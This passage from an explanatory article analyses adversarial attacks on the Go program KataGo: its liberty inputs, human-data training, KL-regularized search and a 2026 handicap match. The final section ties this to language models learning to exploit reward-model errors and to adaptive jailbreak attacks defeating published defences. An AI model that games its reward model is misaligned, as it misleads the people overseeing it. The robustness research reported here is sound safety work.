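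| Pass-alive areas of each player | 2 | that the ring isn't permanently safe, which is also true of most healthy groups |

These inputs helped KataGo learn. When Wu removed them in a two-day test run, along with two small adjustments to how the program passes, KataGo ended up 161 Elo points weaker. It would have needed about 1.55 times as much training to catch up.

The ladder inputs repaired a known weakness because the code reads the ladder to its end and gives the network the outcome. This reading takes little compute, since a ladder hardly branches. The liberty inputs describe only the current board, so the network still has to predict what will happen.

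The liberty markers also come too late for most rings. In the captures that Wang and colleagues measured, the ring was captured on average six to eight moves after KataGo's last chance to save it, and the attacker makes about four or five of those moves. If each one fills a liberty, the ring still has four or five liberties when KataGo makes its fatal mistake, so the marker for three liberties appears only once the ring is lost. This is a rough estimate, because some of the moves only delay or prepare the capture.

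Even a marker that appears in time may not be enough. In the short traps from the section on search, the attacker needed only two moves to finish, so the marker for two liberties was probably already on. KataGo still chose the wrong move in all six at 5,000 visits. A group with two liberties is often safe because it can extend or capture, and the network has to learn when it isn't. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, describes Go networks in general as weak in positions with very large groups and capturing races.

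AlphaGo's inputs were more detailed. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes a Go network with 48 input grids, eight of them for liberties. In AlphaGo, these eight show whether a group has one, two, and so on up to seven liberties, or eight or more. In the invented race from an earlier section, the ring began with twelve liberties and the stones inside it had eight, and the ring fell behind when it was down to seven. AlphaGo's inputs would then have shown seven against "eight or more", whereas KataGo's network has to compute both numbers.

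Teaching notes from the University of Alberta list another AlphaGo input, the number of liberties a group would have after each possible move. KataGo's inputs mark the liberties before the move instead. This difference is relevant to the atari-adversary's attack, in which KataGo connects a bamboo joint and leaves its whole ring with one liberty. KataGo's superko input has the same limitation in the gift attack, since it also describes the position before the move.

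Giving KataGo's network an exact liberty count for every group would be easy, because the program already counts liberties correctly when it removes captured stones. If Wu is right that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly around a loop, the exact input would make that counting unnecessary. If the network still misjudged rings, something else would have to be the cause. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

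Even exact counts wouldn't settle every race, because the result also depends on eyes, shared liberties, kos and possible connections. Code that worked out the result, as the ladder code does for ladders, would need a much larger search. If each side had five sensible moves at every turn, reading eight moves ahead would mean checking 5⁸, or 390,625, lines of play, whereas a thirty-move ladder has essentially one. Wang and colleagues also point out that hand-coding can't fix a flaw nobody has noticed.

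### Positions chosen by people

A programmer can change which positions a network practises from without changing its inputs. KataGo did this before anyone had found the cyclic attack, according to *Experimental Neural Nets*, the notes to an early release. It still generated all its training data by playing itself, but it took between 5% and 10% of the positions for those games from human games and other outside sources.

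In most cases KataGo began a self-play game from the outside position. In a few, the position also came with a hint, an unexpected move that might be good, which KataGo's search had to examine in more depth. The search and the result of the game still determined whether the move was good, so a bad hint wasted some computation but taught the network little that was wrong.

The networks in that release also trained on the Flying Dagger, a family of corner openings that programs used to misplay. According to the release notes, the hope was that the networks would understand the opening significantly better, though perhaps still imperfectly because it is so complex. Wang and colleagues consider the problem solved in KataGo.

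Openings are especially suited to this kind of repair because they start in a nearly empty corner. Exactly the same positions come up again and again, so a large collection of variations can cover most of what an opponent will try. Rings, however, can form anywhere on the board with any stones around them, so a network trained on a set of ring positions has to generalise from them. KataGo did not generalise well enough from its training on hand-picked rings.

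People can also choose a training position because they can't solve it themselves. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, an 18th-century collection by the Japanese master Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, is reputed to be the hardest Go problem in the world. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu then worked, describes how he trained KataGo on the problem after learning from the analyst Thomas Redecker that programs uniformly failed to solve it. KataGo trained for a week on 28 GPUs, with about 70% of its games starting from positions in the problem.

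People used their knowledge to choose where the program should look, and the resulting network still found a few key moves and variations that they had missed. According to KataGo's page, these discoveries started major advances in how people understand the problem.

The drawback of this method is that each repair is narrow. The week spent on one problem took up to 196 GPU-days, more than a third of the computation for KataGo's original 19-day run. Training on a narrow set of positions can also damage a network's other skills unless it trains on ordinary games as well. The KataGo project has a network trained specifically for 9×9 boards, partly on large trees of positions that the main networks had misjudged. It is among the strongest networks at that size, but the project warns that it will have forgotten how to evaluate other board sizes.

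Small amounts of outside positions mixed into ordinary training seem to have little effect on general strength. The notes on the networks trained with 5–10% outside positions describe them as "not necessarily stronger" than the last networks trained without any.

### Records of human games

AlphaGo learned to predict human moves before it played against itself. According to the Alberta notes, that first stage used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS server. A program that starts this way is exposed to human habits, such as protecting a weak group when far ahead, before it develops its own. Those human habits might protect a ring, but the game records contain very few examples of rings in danger.

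In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu wrote that a notable case of a large, unsafe ring comes up in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the Go news. He estimated that such rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, which would be fewer than 160 of the 160,000 human games AlphaGo trained on. If we assume, for illustration, that the ring stayed in danger for 20 moves in each, these games would supply at most about 3,200 of the 29.4 million positions, or one in 9,000. KataGo's developers started a few tenths of a percent of its training games from ring positions, several times Wu's upper limit for ordinary play, and KataGo still learned to handle only some kinds of ring.

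Training on human games may also teach a program that large rings are safe, as KataGo learned from its own games. Strong players notice the threat early, so they save the ring or never build it. A policy network trained on these games gets examples of the defensive move but not of what happens without it, and a value network gets examples in which the ring usually survives.

Tests so far don't show whether starting from human games helps. FAR AI lists FineArt, Golaxy, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai among the programs that the cyclic attack works against. ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai reproduce DeepMind's self-play methods, so attacking them doesn't test the effect of human data. FineArt and Golaxy are proprietary, and it isn't clear how much the attacked versions had learned from human games. The hybrid convolutional-transformer program described earlier learned partly from human games and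 remained vulnerable, but it also learned from the games of convolutional programs, which could have passed on their error. AlphaGo would be the most useful program to test, but DeepMind never released it.

### Two moves with a probability of one in ten thousand

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol shows that a policy trained on human games can underrate a strong move without preventing search from finding it. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was a stone on the fifth line, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Professionals normally consider this too high because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath, and several commentators first thought it was a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's policy gave the move a probability of about one in ten thousand, but the search preferred it to the usual moves. AlphaGo won the game.

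In the fourth game, Lee was behind when he played a wedge between black stones in the centre at move 78. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had also given this move a probability of about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wrote during the game that the value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70% at that move, and that the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo resigned after move 180, giving Lee his only win in the match.

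The two moves had similar probabilities but came at different depths in the search. Move 37 was AlphaGo's own, so it was one of the first moves in the tree, and the whole search was available to examine it. Move 78 was the opponent's reply, several moves deep in any line AlphaGo considered beforehand. The search divides its visits among all lines of play, so an unlikely reply at that depth may get none.

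The game resembles the cyclic attack in that the program's estimate of its winning chances stays high for several moves after the decisive mistake. But few professionals would have found Lee's wedge, whereas novices can learn to defend against a ring attack. The game involved no ring, so it isn't evidence that AlphaGo had that weakness. It shows that a program can start from 160,000 human games and still miss a strong human move, because the policy learns what people usually play.

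### Penalising moves that people would not play

When a program first learns from human games, later self-play gradually replaces what it learned from them. Search can instead apply human knowledge at every move, by rewarding the program for good results and penalising it for straying from a policy trained on human games. Jacob, David Wu (KataGo's developer) and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* to build strong programs that still play like people.

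Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that the human-trained policy gives to move $a$, and let $Q(a)$ be the program's estimate of the move's value. The program chooses its own probabilities $\pi(a)$ to make the following as large as possible:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected result. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the program plays exactly like the human policy and grows as the two differ. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the difference counts. At the best choice of $\pi$, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't improve the total, so $Q(a) - \lambda \ln(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ must be the same for every move. Solving for $\pi$ gives

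$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Take an invented position with a usual move, to which people give a probability of 0.3, and a rare one at 0.0001, about the figure for move 37. The values are winning chances, 0.50 for the usual move and 0.55 for the rare one. For simplicity, the program chooses only between these two. The rare move's odds against the usual one are

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.3}\times e^{(0.55-0.50)/\lambda}$$

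With $\lambda = 0.01$, the exponential is $e^5 \approx 148$ and the odds of the rare move are 0.049, so the program plays it about 5% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the exponential is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$ and the odds are 7.3, so the program plays it 88% of the time.

A small change in $\lambda$ can change which move a program prefers. If it always plays a move with human probability $p$, its penalty is $\lambda \ln(1/p)$, which is $9.2\lambda$ for the rare move and $1.2\lambda$ for the usual one. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the rare move has a value of 0.55 − 0.092 = 0.458 after the penalty, and the usual one has 0.50 − 0.012 = 0.488. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the values are 0.504 and 0.494, so the program now prefers the rare move.

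If two moves have equal values, the exponentials cancel and the program follows the human policy. This happens when KataGo misjudges an endangered ring as safe, because it rates both the move that saves the ring and a move elsewhere as winning. The program will then save the ring only if the human policy gives the saving move a high probability. A policy trained on game records with hardly any endangered rings may not do so.

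Suppose, optimistically, that it does. It gives the saving move 0.4 and the move elsewhere 0.2, while KataGo's value estimate favours the move elsewhere by only 0.005, because that move gains a few points. These numbers are also invented. The table compares the two examples at the same settings of $\lambda$.

| λ | Plays the better but rare move | Saves the ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 64% |
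| 0.01 | 5% | 55% |
| 0.005 | 88% | 42% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | 1% |

A penalty strong enough to save the ring more often than not also suppresses the new move. The exact figures depend on the invented numbers, but the conflict is real, because the rule treats every disagreement between the value estimate and human habit the same way, whether the estimate is right, as with the new move, or wrong, as with the ring. Even at the strongest setting, the program plays elsewhere about a third of the time, because it then copies the human policy, which does so one time in three.

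Jacob and colleagues prove that in a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, play under this penalty comes close to an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as $\lambda$ does. But the equilibrium is for a game with the values the algorithm is given. If the network supplies those values and gives a doomed ring a 98% chance of winning, the guarantee does not apply to real Go, and the program may still be exploitable.

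### The test in Go

Jacob and colleagues tested the rule above in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. In Go and chess they used ordinary tree search, with the human-trained policy in place of the self-taught one. Tree search already applies a penalty of this kind, because the PUCT formula keeps the visits close to the policy's probabilities unless the values differ. KataGo's search is therefore always pulled towards its own self-taught policy, with a strength set by the constant $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$.

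In tree search, a human policy mainly delays the discovery of rare moves. At KataGo's settings, an untried move starts 0.2 behind. A move with a policy probability of 0.0001 gets its first visit only when its bonus of $1.1 \times 0.0001 \times \sqrt{N}$ makes up that deficit, which takes about 3.3 million visits. At most practical search depths, this delay amounts to a ban. But once the search has found that the move is better by 0.05, it gives the move most of the visits that follow, whereas the penalty in the formula still applies after the program has found the move's value.

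For the Go experiment, the team trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested how often it predicted the move played in about 6,500 games from 2015 and 2016. The search made only 50 visits per move. For comparison, the table includes a chess network trained to imitate players rated 1900 to 1999 on the website Lichess.

| Pull towards the human policy | Go: moves predicted | Chess: moves predicted |
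| --- | --- | --- |
| No search, pure imitation | 57.8% | 53.2% |
| $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}} = 10$ | 58.1% | 53.6% |
| $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}} = 5$ | 58.3% | 54.0% |
| $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}} = 2$ | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}} = 1$ | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}} = 0.5$ | 57.1% | 52.4% |

The best setting improved the prediction of human moves in Go by only 0.7 percentage points, but the standard error is about 0.1, so the gain is probably real. With search, the network also won more than 85% of its games against the version without search. A program can therefore become both stronger and more human-like, up to a point. As the pull toward human play weakens below $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}} = 2$, the program's moves match people's less and less often.

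These results measure agreement with professionals in ordinary games, and the team didn't test ring positions. Their value network also learned from human games, so its training data contained as few endangered rings as the policy network's. At 50 visits, the search would seldom find a capture several moves ahead.

The results were more striking in Diplomacy, where a program with a mild penalty ($\lambda = 0.001$) scored about 5% more than the same search without a penalty and also predicted human moves better. Human knowledge seemed to improve strength there without a trade-off, but this may not carry over to Go. The opponents in Diplomacy were programs that mostly played like people, and a player facing six others gains from anticipating their moves. An attacker in Go has learned to play in ways that people don't, so expecting human moves from it could even hurt.

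### KataGo's network trained on human games

KataGo now has a network of this type. In July 2024 its developers released Human SL (for "supervised learning"), which predicts the moves of players of different ranks and periods. In one position from the release notes for KataGo 1.15.0, it predicts that a 20-kyu beginner playing Black would answer White's last move with a stone touching it, while a 9-dan player would strike at a specific weak point, which deeper analysis confirms is one of the best moves.

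According to the notes, the network's predictions without search resemble a player's first instinct, so they are less accurate for top players, who read ahead. Users can run the network alongside an ordinary KataGo network to make the program imitate a chosen rank or play strongly in a human style.

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, studied how best to turn the model's move probabilities into moves. A compromise between two common methods, always playing the most probable move and sampling at random from the probabilities, came closer to the strength they wanted. Also accounting for each move's distance from the previous one made the play more human-like. They measured human-likeness by the share of moves that matched human moves, the likelihood of the human moves, and that distance.

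There is no known test of Human SL on cyclic groups, though one would be fairly easy to run. Wang and colleagues' pairs of boards, which differ by one stone, would show whether the network's evaluation changes when a ring closes. The positions where KataGo had its last chance to save a ring would show how much probability Human SL gives the saving move. The test should cover several ranks, because weaker players defend unnecessarily, and a network that imitates them might save more rings than one that imitates professionals. That would be useful protection, but it wouldn't mean that the network had detected the danger.

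A trained attacker could still adapt. If the human policy is part of the fixed program, the attacker can query it during training and look for rings that people of the chosen rank would also neglect. Such rings may be harder to find, but earlier defences failed against adaptive attacks, which is a reason not to assume that none exist.

### What human data costs in strength

Imitation alone produces weak players. Jacob and colleagues note that Go networks trained only on top players' games haven't got past a middling expert level on online servers. In chess, the network in the table falls hundreds of Elo points short of the players it imitates. A network can match a strong player on most moves and still lose because of a few bad ones, and without search it can't look ahead to catch them.

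The effect of starting from human games and then continuing with self-play is much harder to isolate. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, but the two programs also differed in network design and search. AlphaGo Master was much closer to AlphaGo Zero in method, though it started from human games and used hand-coded inputs. It lost 89 of 100 games to AlphaGo Zero, a gap of about 360 Elo points. But that version of AlphaGo Zero had trained for 40 days with a larger network than in AlphaGo Zero's first run, which may account for some of the lead. The match also doesn't separate the effect of the human games from that of the hand-coded inputs.

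Removing KataGo's Go-specific inputs made it learn more slowly, which suggests that they weren't the problem. Starting from human games could plausibly steer early training towards lines people like, which self-play would then improve even when other lines would be better. The network that DeepMind trained on human games for comparison with AlphaGo Zero can't test this, because it never went on to play against itself. Its defeat shows only the limit of imitation.

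Some evidence suggests that human knowledge could help. In DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo, the policy trained on human games worked better inside the search than a stronger policy improved through self-play. The team suggested this was because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play favours the single best one. A search can examine several reasonable moves and reject the bad ones, but it rarely finds a move that the policy has almost ruled out, such as one that saves a ring. A varied policy might therefore help where the self-taught one is confidently wrong.

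Permanently biasing a program towards human play weakens it more clearly. KataGo 1.15.3 came with an example setting that combines search with a bias towards the moves of 9-dan players, and its notes describe the result as "possibly mildly-superhuman." An older KataGo network without that bias was already more than 600 Elo points above the best human at 512 visits, by the estimate in the first section. The two estimates come from different methods and the first is only a guess, but keeping a noticeably human style seems to remove much of the program's lead.

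### New moves and what people learned from them

The program that played Move 37 was first trained on human games, so starting from human games doesn't prevent a program from finding new ideas. Self-play and search can move it away from the human moves it first learned when it estimates that other moves are better. AlphaGo Zero, which never trained on human games, went further and came to prefer corner sequences that were new to professionals.

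Two studies examined whether people learn from such moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the choices of a strong Go program. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

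The timing fits the idea that people learned from the programs, but a historical comparison can't prove it. Players also gained a tool for checking their games at home, which could improve their moves without giving them new ideas. And because a Go program judged the quality of moves, players who copied the programs' style would score better even where that style was no improvement. This bias matters more for openings, where the differences between moves are small, than for clear mistakes.

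In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether people can learn from a chess program. They searched AlphaZero's internal activations for patterns that corresponded to its choice of plan, and kept those that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. That is a very small group, and practice with this unusual type of puzzle may explain part of the improvement.

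If people learn from new moves, a program tied closely to human play has less to teach them. In the worked example with $\lambda = 0.01$, the program plays the rare move only one time in twenty, even though it has calculated that the move raises its winning chance by five percentage points. Someone who studied its games would mostly see the usual move and might conclude that the program rates it best. For a learner who finds a superhuman program's moves incomprehensible, though, the closeness to human play in Jacob and colleagues' approach is an advantage. The KataGo project offers Human SL alongside its ordinary networks, so a player can compare what a person of a given rank would do with the strongest network's top choice.

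## Is a program that can be beaten this way still superhuman?

Wang and colleagues used the word "superhuman" in the title of their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, for a program that one of them could beat by hand. FAR AI also uses the word, describing the 100,000 visits at which Pelrine beat KataGo as a setting that "would normally be strongly superhuman." A LessWrong contributor took the opposite view in the 2023 post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Both sides accept the game results but disagree about what a program has to do to count as superhuman.

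### Who beat KataGo?

The post argues that the strongest programs aren't superhuman because people who know the attack can beat them. The network that Pelrine's team attacked was no stronger before anyone knew about rings, so on this view it wasn't superhuman then either. The author first wrote that Go was no longer "solved", but readers objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out its result under perfect play. Nobody has done that for Go, so the author changed the title.

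One commenter still found the framing misleading, because a program had discovered the strategy, using 7% to 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, so you could say that the adversary beat KataGo and Pelrine only played the moves. The author replied with a chess example. Someone preparing to play Magnus Carlsen, the longtime world number one, would study his games with a computer. If the computer found a refutation of one of his favourite openings and the challenger won with it, nobody would say that the computer had beaten Carlsen, and they wouldn't credit a friend or a book that had supplied the same line either.

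The commenter wasn't fully convinced. If a computer could query a simulated Carlsen millions of times and train against it, it would be unclear who should get credit for a win.

The author's answer to this is the strongest part of the case. Nobody can memorise every winning line, so the computer has to supply something short enough to learn and general enough to use in new positions. When a human trainer teaches something like that, players call it a tactic, and learning tactics is how people get better at the game. The author accepted that if the computer found two silly opening moves that would give Carlsen a stroke, playing them wouldn't count as beating him. By that test the cyclic attack is a legitimate way to win, since it works by surrounding stones and capturing them.

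The comparison also shows how unusual KataGo's weakness is. The author expected a computer to find flaws in Carlsen's play, but only flaws that another top grandmaster could exploit. The cyclic-adversary, however, beats KataGo even though it loses to amateurs. Unlike a frozen network, Carlsen would also change his play after losing.

### How narrow is the flaw?

People who still call these programs superhuman are referring to their results against opponents who are trying to play good Go. One commenter called KataGo strongly superhuman "unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness," a description most people on either side of the debate could accept.

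The American Go teacher Nate Morse made a fuller case for KataGo in an August 2026 interview with the game designer Lantz, in *go lives*. He is confident that KataGo is within one stone (about 14 points) of perfect play, and thinks it is probably within about seven points. He expects it to have many weaknesses besides rings, most of them too complicated for people to use. But he finds adversarial strategies boring, because each one exploits only the current network and the developers can train the next one to resist it. Any human player would also have mistakes to find, and he considers it "kind of rude" to hunt for them.

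Nobody can check how far KataGo is from perfect play. Morse bases his estimate partly on the fact that top programs barely beat one another, but programs that share a blind spot would also play close games. He also specifies a perfect opponent that doesn't know which mistakes KataGo makes, so his estimate is little evidence about opponents that do know, which are the subject of the dispute.

The rarity of large rings isn't much protection either. Wu estimates that they appear in fewer than one game in a thousand, but that applies to players who aren't trying to build them, and an attacker can try in every game. Morse is right that the original attack no longer works, but developers have so far needed a new fix for each new attack, including the gift attack, which doesn't use rings.

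Ratings can't settle whether such a program is superhuman. The adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, which is stronger than any human. A member of Wang's team calculated in the LessWrong thread that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player, then rated 3,828, would be rated about 3,245, in the world's top 250. Yet that team member, a weak amateur, beats the adversary. Similarly, KataGo's rating can be accurate against the world's professionals without reflecting its results against the opponent it does worst against.

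### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The best recent test of KataGo's ordinary strength was a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026 against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who took a two-stone handicap. Shin received 50 million won per game and another 50 million for each win. According to the Korean journalist Son, he asked for two stones because he believed that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game," while three stones would have made him the favourite. KataGo played White and got only half a point of komi. Go programs put Shin about 18.5 points ahead at the start.

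The conditions favored Shin in other ways. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*, he had five hours per game plus a final 30-second period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo had to stop computing while Shin was thinking.

Even so, KataGo could examine 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. If these are visits, that is about 50 times the 512 visits at which an older network was already rated more than 500 Elo points above the best human. It isn't clear which network KataGo used in Seoul.

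Morse thinks the organisers had also set KataGo's handicap mode below full strength. KataGo learns this mode from games in which one copy searches more than the other, and the mode makes it play riskier moves against an opponent it expects to out-read. Next year the organisers may use the full mode and let KataGo compute during its opponent's turns.

| Game | Moves | Result | Points KataGo gained from the start |
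| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 245 | Shin resigned, 28.8 points behind | about 47 |
| 2 | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 | about 14 |
| 3 | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 | about 7 |

The last column compares each result with Shin's opening lead of 18.5 points. KataGo outplayed him in all three games, but the two he won ended before it had caught up. Morse says that Shin deliberately gave up some of the points he lost in the third game, in small amounts, to keep the position simple.

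Humans rarely win at this handicap. By Morse's account, the Chinese program FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who start with two stones, and Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice even with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. If his chance in each game had been 10%, he would have won at least two of three games less than 3% of the time. His real chance was therefore probably higher, helped by months of preparation and the long time limit, but three games are too few to estimate how much higher. Shin told The Korea Times (2026) that he couldn't say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently at two stones.

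### Did Shin use a known weakness?

Morse says the ring weakness was "not at all part" of Shin's wins. He thinks Shin could have tried to exploit it, but that this would have been lame because anyone can do it. He also doubts the familiar versions of the attack would still have worked.

Shin planned to protect his lead by avoiding fights. The plan failed in the first game, when KataGo played an odd corner move early. Shin judged that the move lost about one point, but it made a month of preparation useless, and he later lost a fight along the lower side.

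In the second game Shin steered the opening into a memorised sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Yangcheng Evening News identifies the sequence as the Flying Dagger, on which KataGo had extra training. None of the accounts reports a mistake by KataGo there. According to Morse, KataGo predicted that the sequence would be hard for its opponent because its training included nothing about people memorising openings. Shin then won a fight in the centre, although his estimated chance of winning dropped to 89% at one point.

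On his first move of the third game, he left the line he had studied with AI, after thinking for two minutes and 25 seconds. He then kept the game quiet to the end. Afterwards he said AI's weakness seems to be that it is too perfect, because it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind.

That may be an effect of self-play. KataGo's search assumes that the opponent will answer about as well as KataGo would, so it rates a trick as worthless if a copy of KataGo would refute it, even if a tired human might fall for it. The handicap mode exists partly to correct this. If this is the explanation, Shin benefited from a limitation of KataGo, but a much smaller one than its error about rings. This limitation helps a player who is already ahead stay ahead. Shin told Kyunghyang Shinmun that in an even game he couldn't expect to win by defending and would have to return to his usual fighting style.

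Pelrine, by contrast, gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won. Shin, the best player in the world, received two stones and lost one game in three, so knowing the attack was worth at least eleven stones to Pelrine, and more given the difference in skill between them. The bots were different versions and handicaps this large are hard to compare, but no plausible correction would close the gap. A member of Wang's team also pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who seems to have repeated the nine-stone wins against several versions of KataGo.

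The match supports calling KataGo superhuman in ordinary play, but Shin didn't try a ring attack, so it doesn't show that people can no longer beat KataGo with one. KataGo's ordinary strength matters most to someone who reviews games with it, while someone who bets on it against a stranger should worry about its weakest point. The 2023 post was right that the word "superhuman" had led people to overlook that weak point.

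### From Go to other AI systems

Wang and colleagues concluded from their attack that a system can be better than any human on average and still fail in the worst case. Tseng and colleagues argued that Go should be one of the easier settings in which to avoid such failures, because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and an attacker can make only legal moves. The program is also much stronger than people, and its search can correct the network's mistakes. Self-play even resembles a defence against attacks, because the program always trains against an opponent trying to beat it. If amateurs can still exploit a weakness despite these advantages, robustness should be harder to achieve in messier tasks.

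The argument is reasonable, but Go programs are unusually exposed to attack. The attacker controls half of the moves in a game that lasts hundreds of turns. It can play a million games against a frozen copy of the program and get a clear result from each. Losing one group can decide the game, and the program cannot ask for help. Attackers of most other systems get fewer attempts and a less exact measure of success. A program trained by self-play has also learned from only one kind of opponent, whereas a language model learns from text by millions of people.

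The 2023 post described a more general problem with the way KataGo counts liberties. Some researchers hope that any capable learner will arrive at the same basic concepts, an idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Liberties seemed an ideal test because they are simple and central to Go, but KataGo learned something that only resembles them. One reader replied that KataGo had almost learned the concept and could learn it fully with better training. The post's author thought this depended on whether KataGo had one or two bugs or an endless supply. Tseng and colleagues later ran nine rounds of attack and defence, and their results look more like an endless supply, at least with the compute they used.

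Language model training has a closer parallel to the attack on KataGo. Developers often train these models against a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. While the reward model stays fixed, the language model gets better at scoring well and can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, much as the adversary exploited KataGo's. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. New ratings should correct the errors if people can judge the answers, and the main burden is collecting the extra data, but this correction isn't available when the answers are too complex for people to judge.

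In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Nikolaus Howe, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested whether larger language models are harder to attack. On several classification tasks, larger models without specific safety training weren't consistently more robust. Adversarial training worked with fewer examples on larger models but used more compute. Attackers succeeded more often when they used more compute, and their gains outpaced the defenders' in every model the team studied. The trends left open the possibility that defenders of very large models would eventually gain the advantage.

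Adaptive attacks matter for language models too. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Both studies predate the strongest models of 2026, so they don't show how hard those models are to attack.
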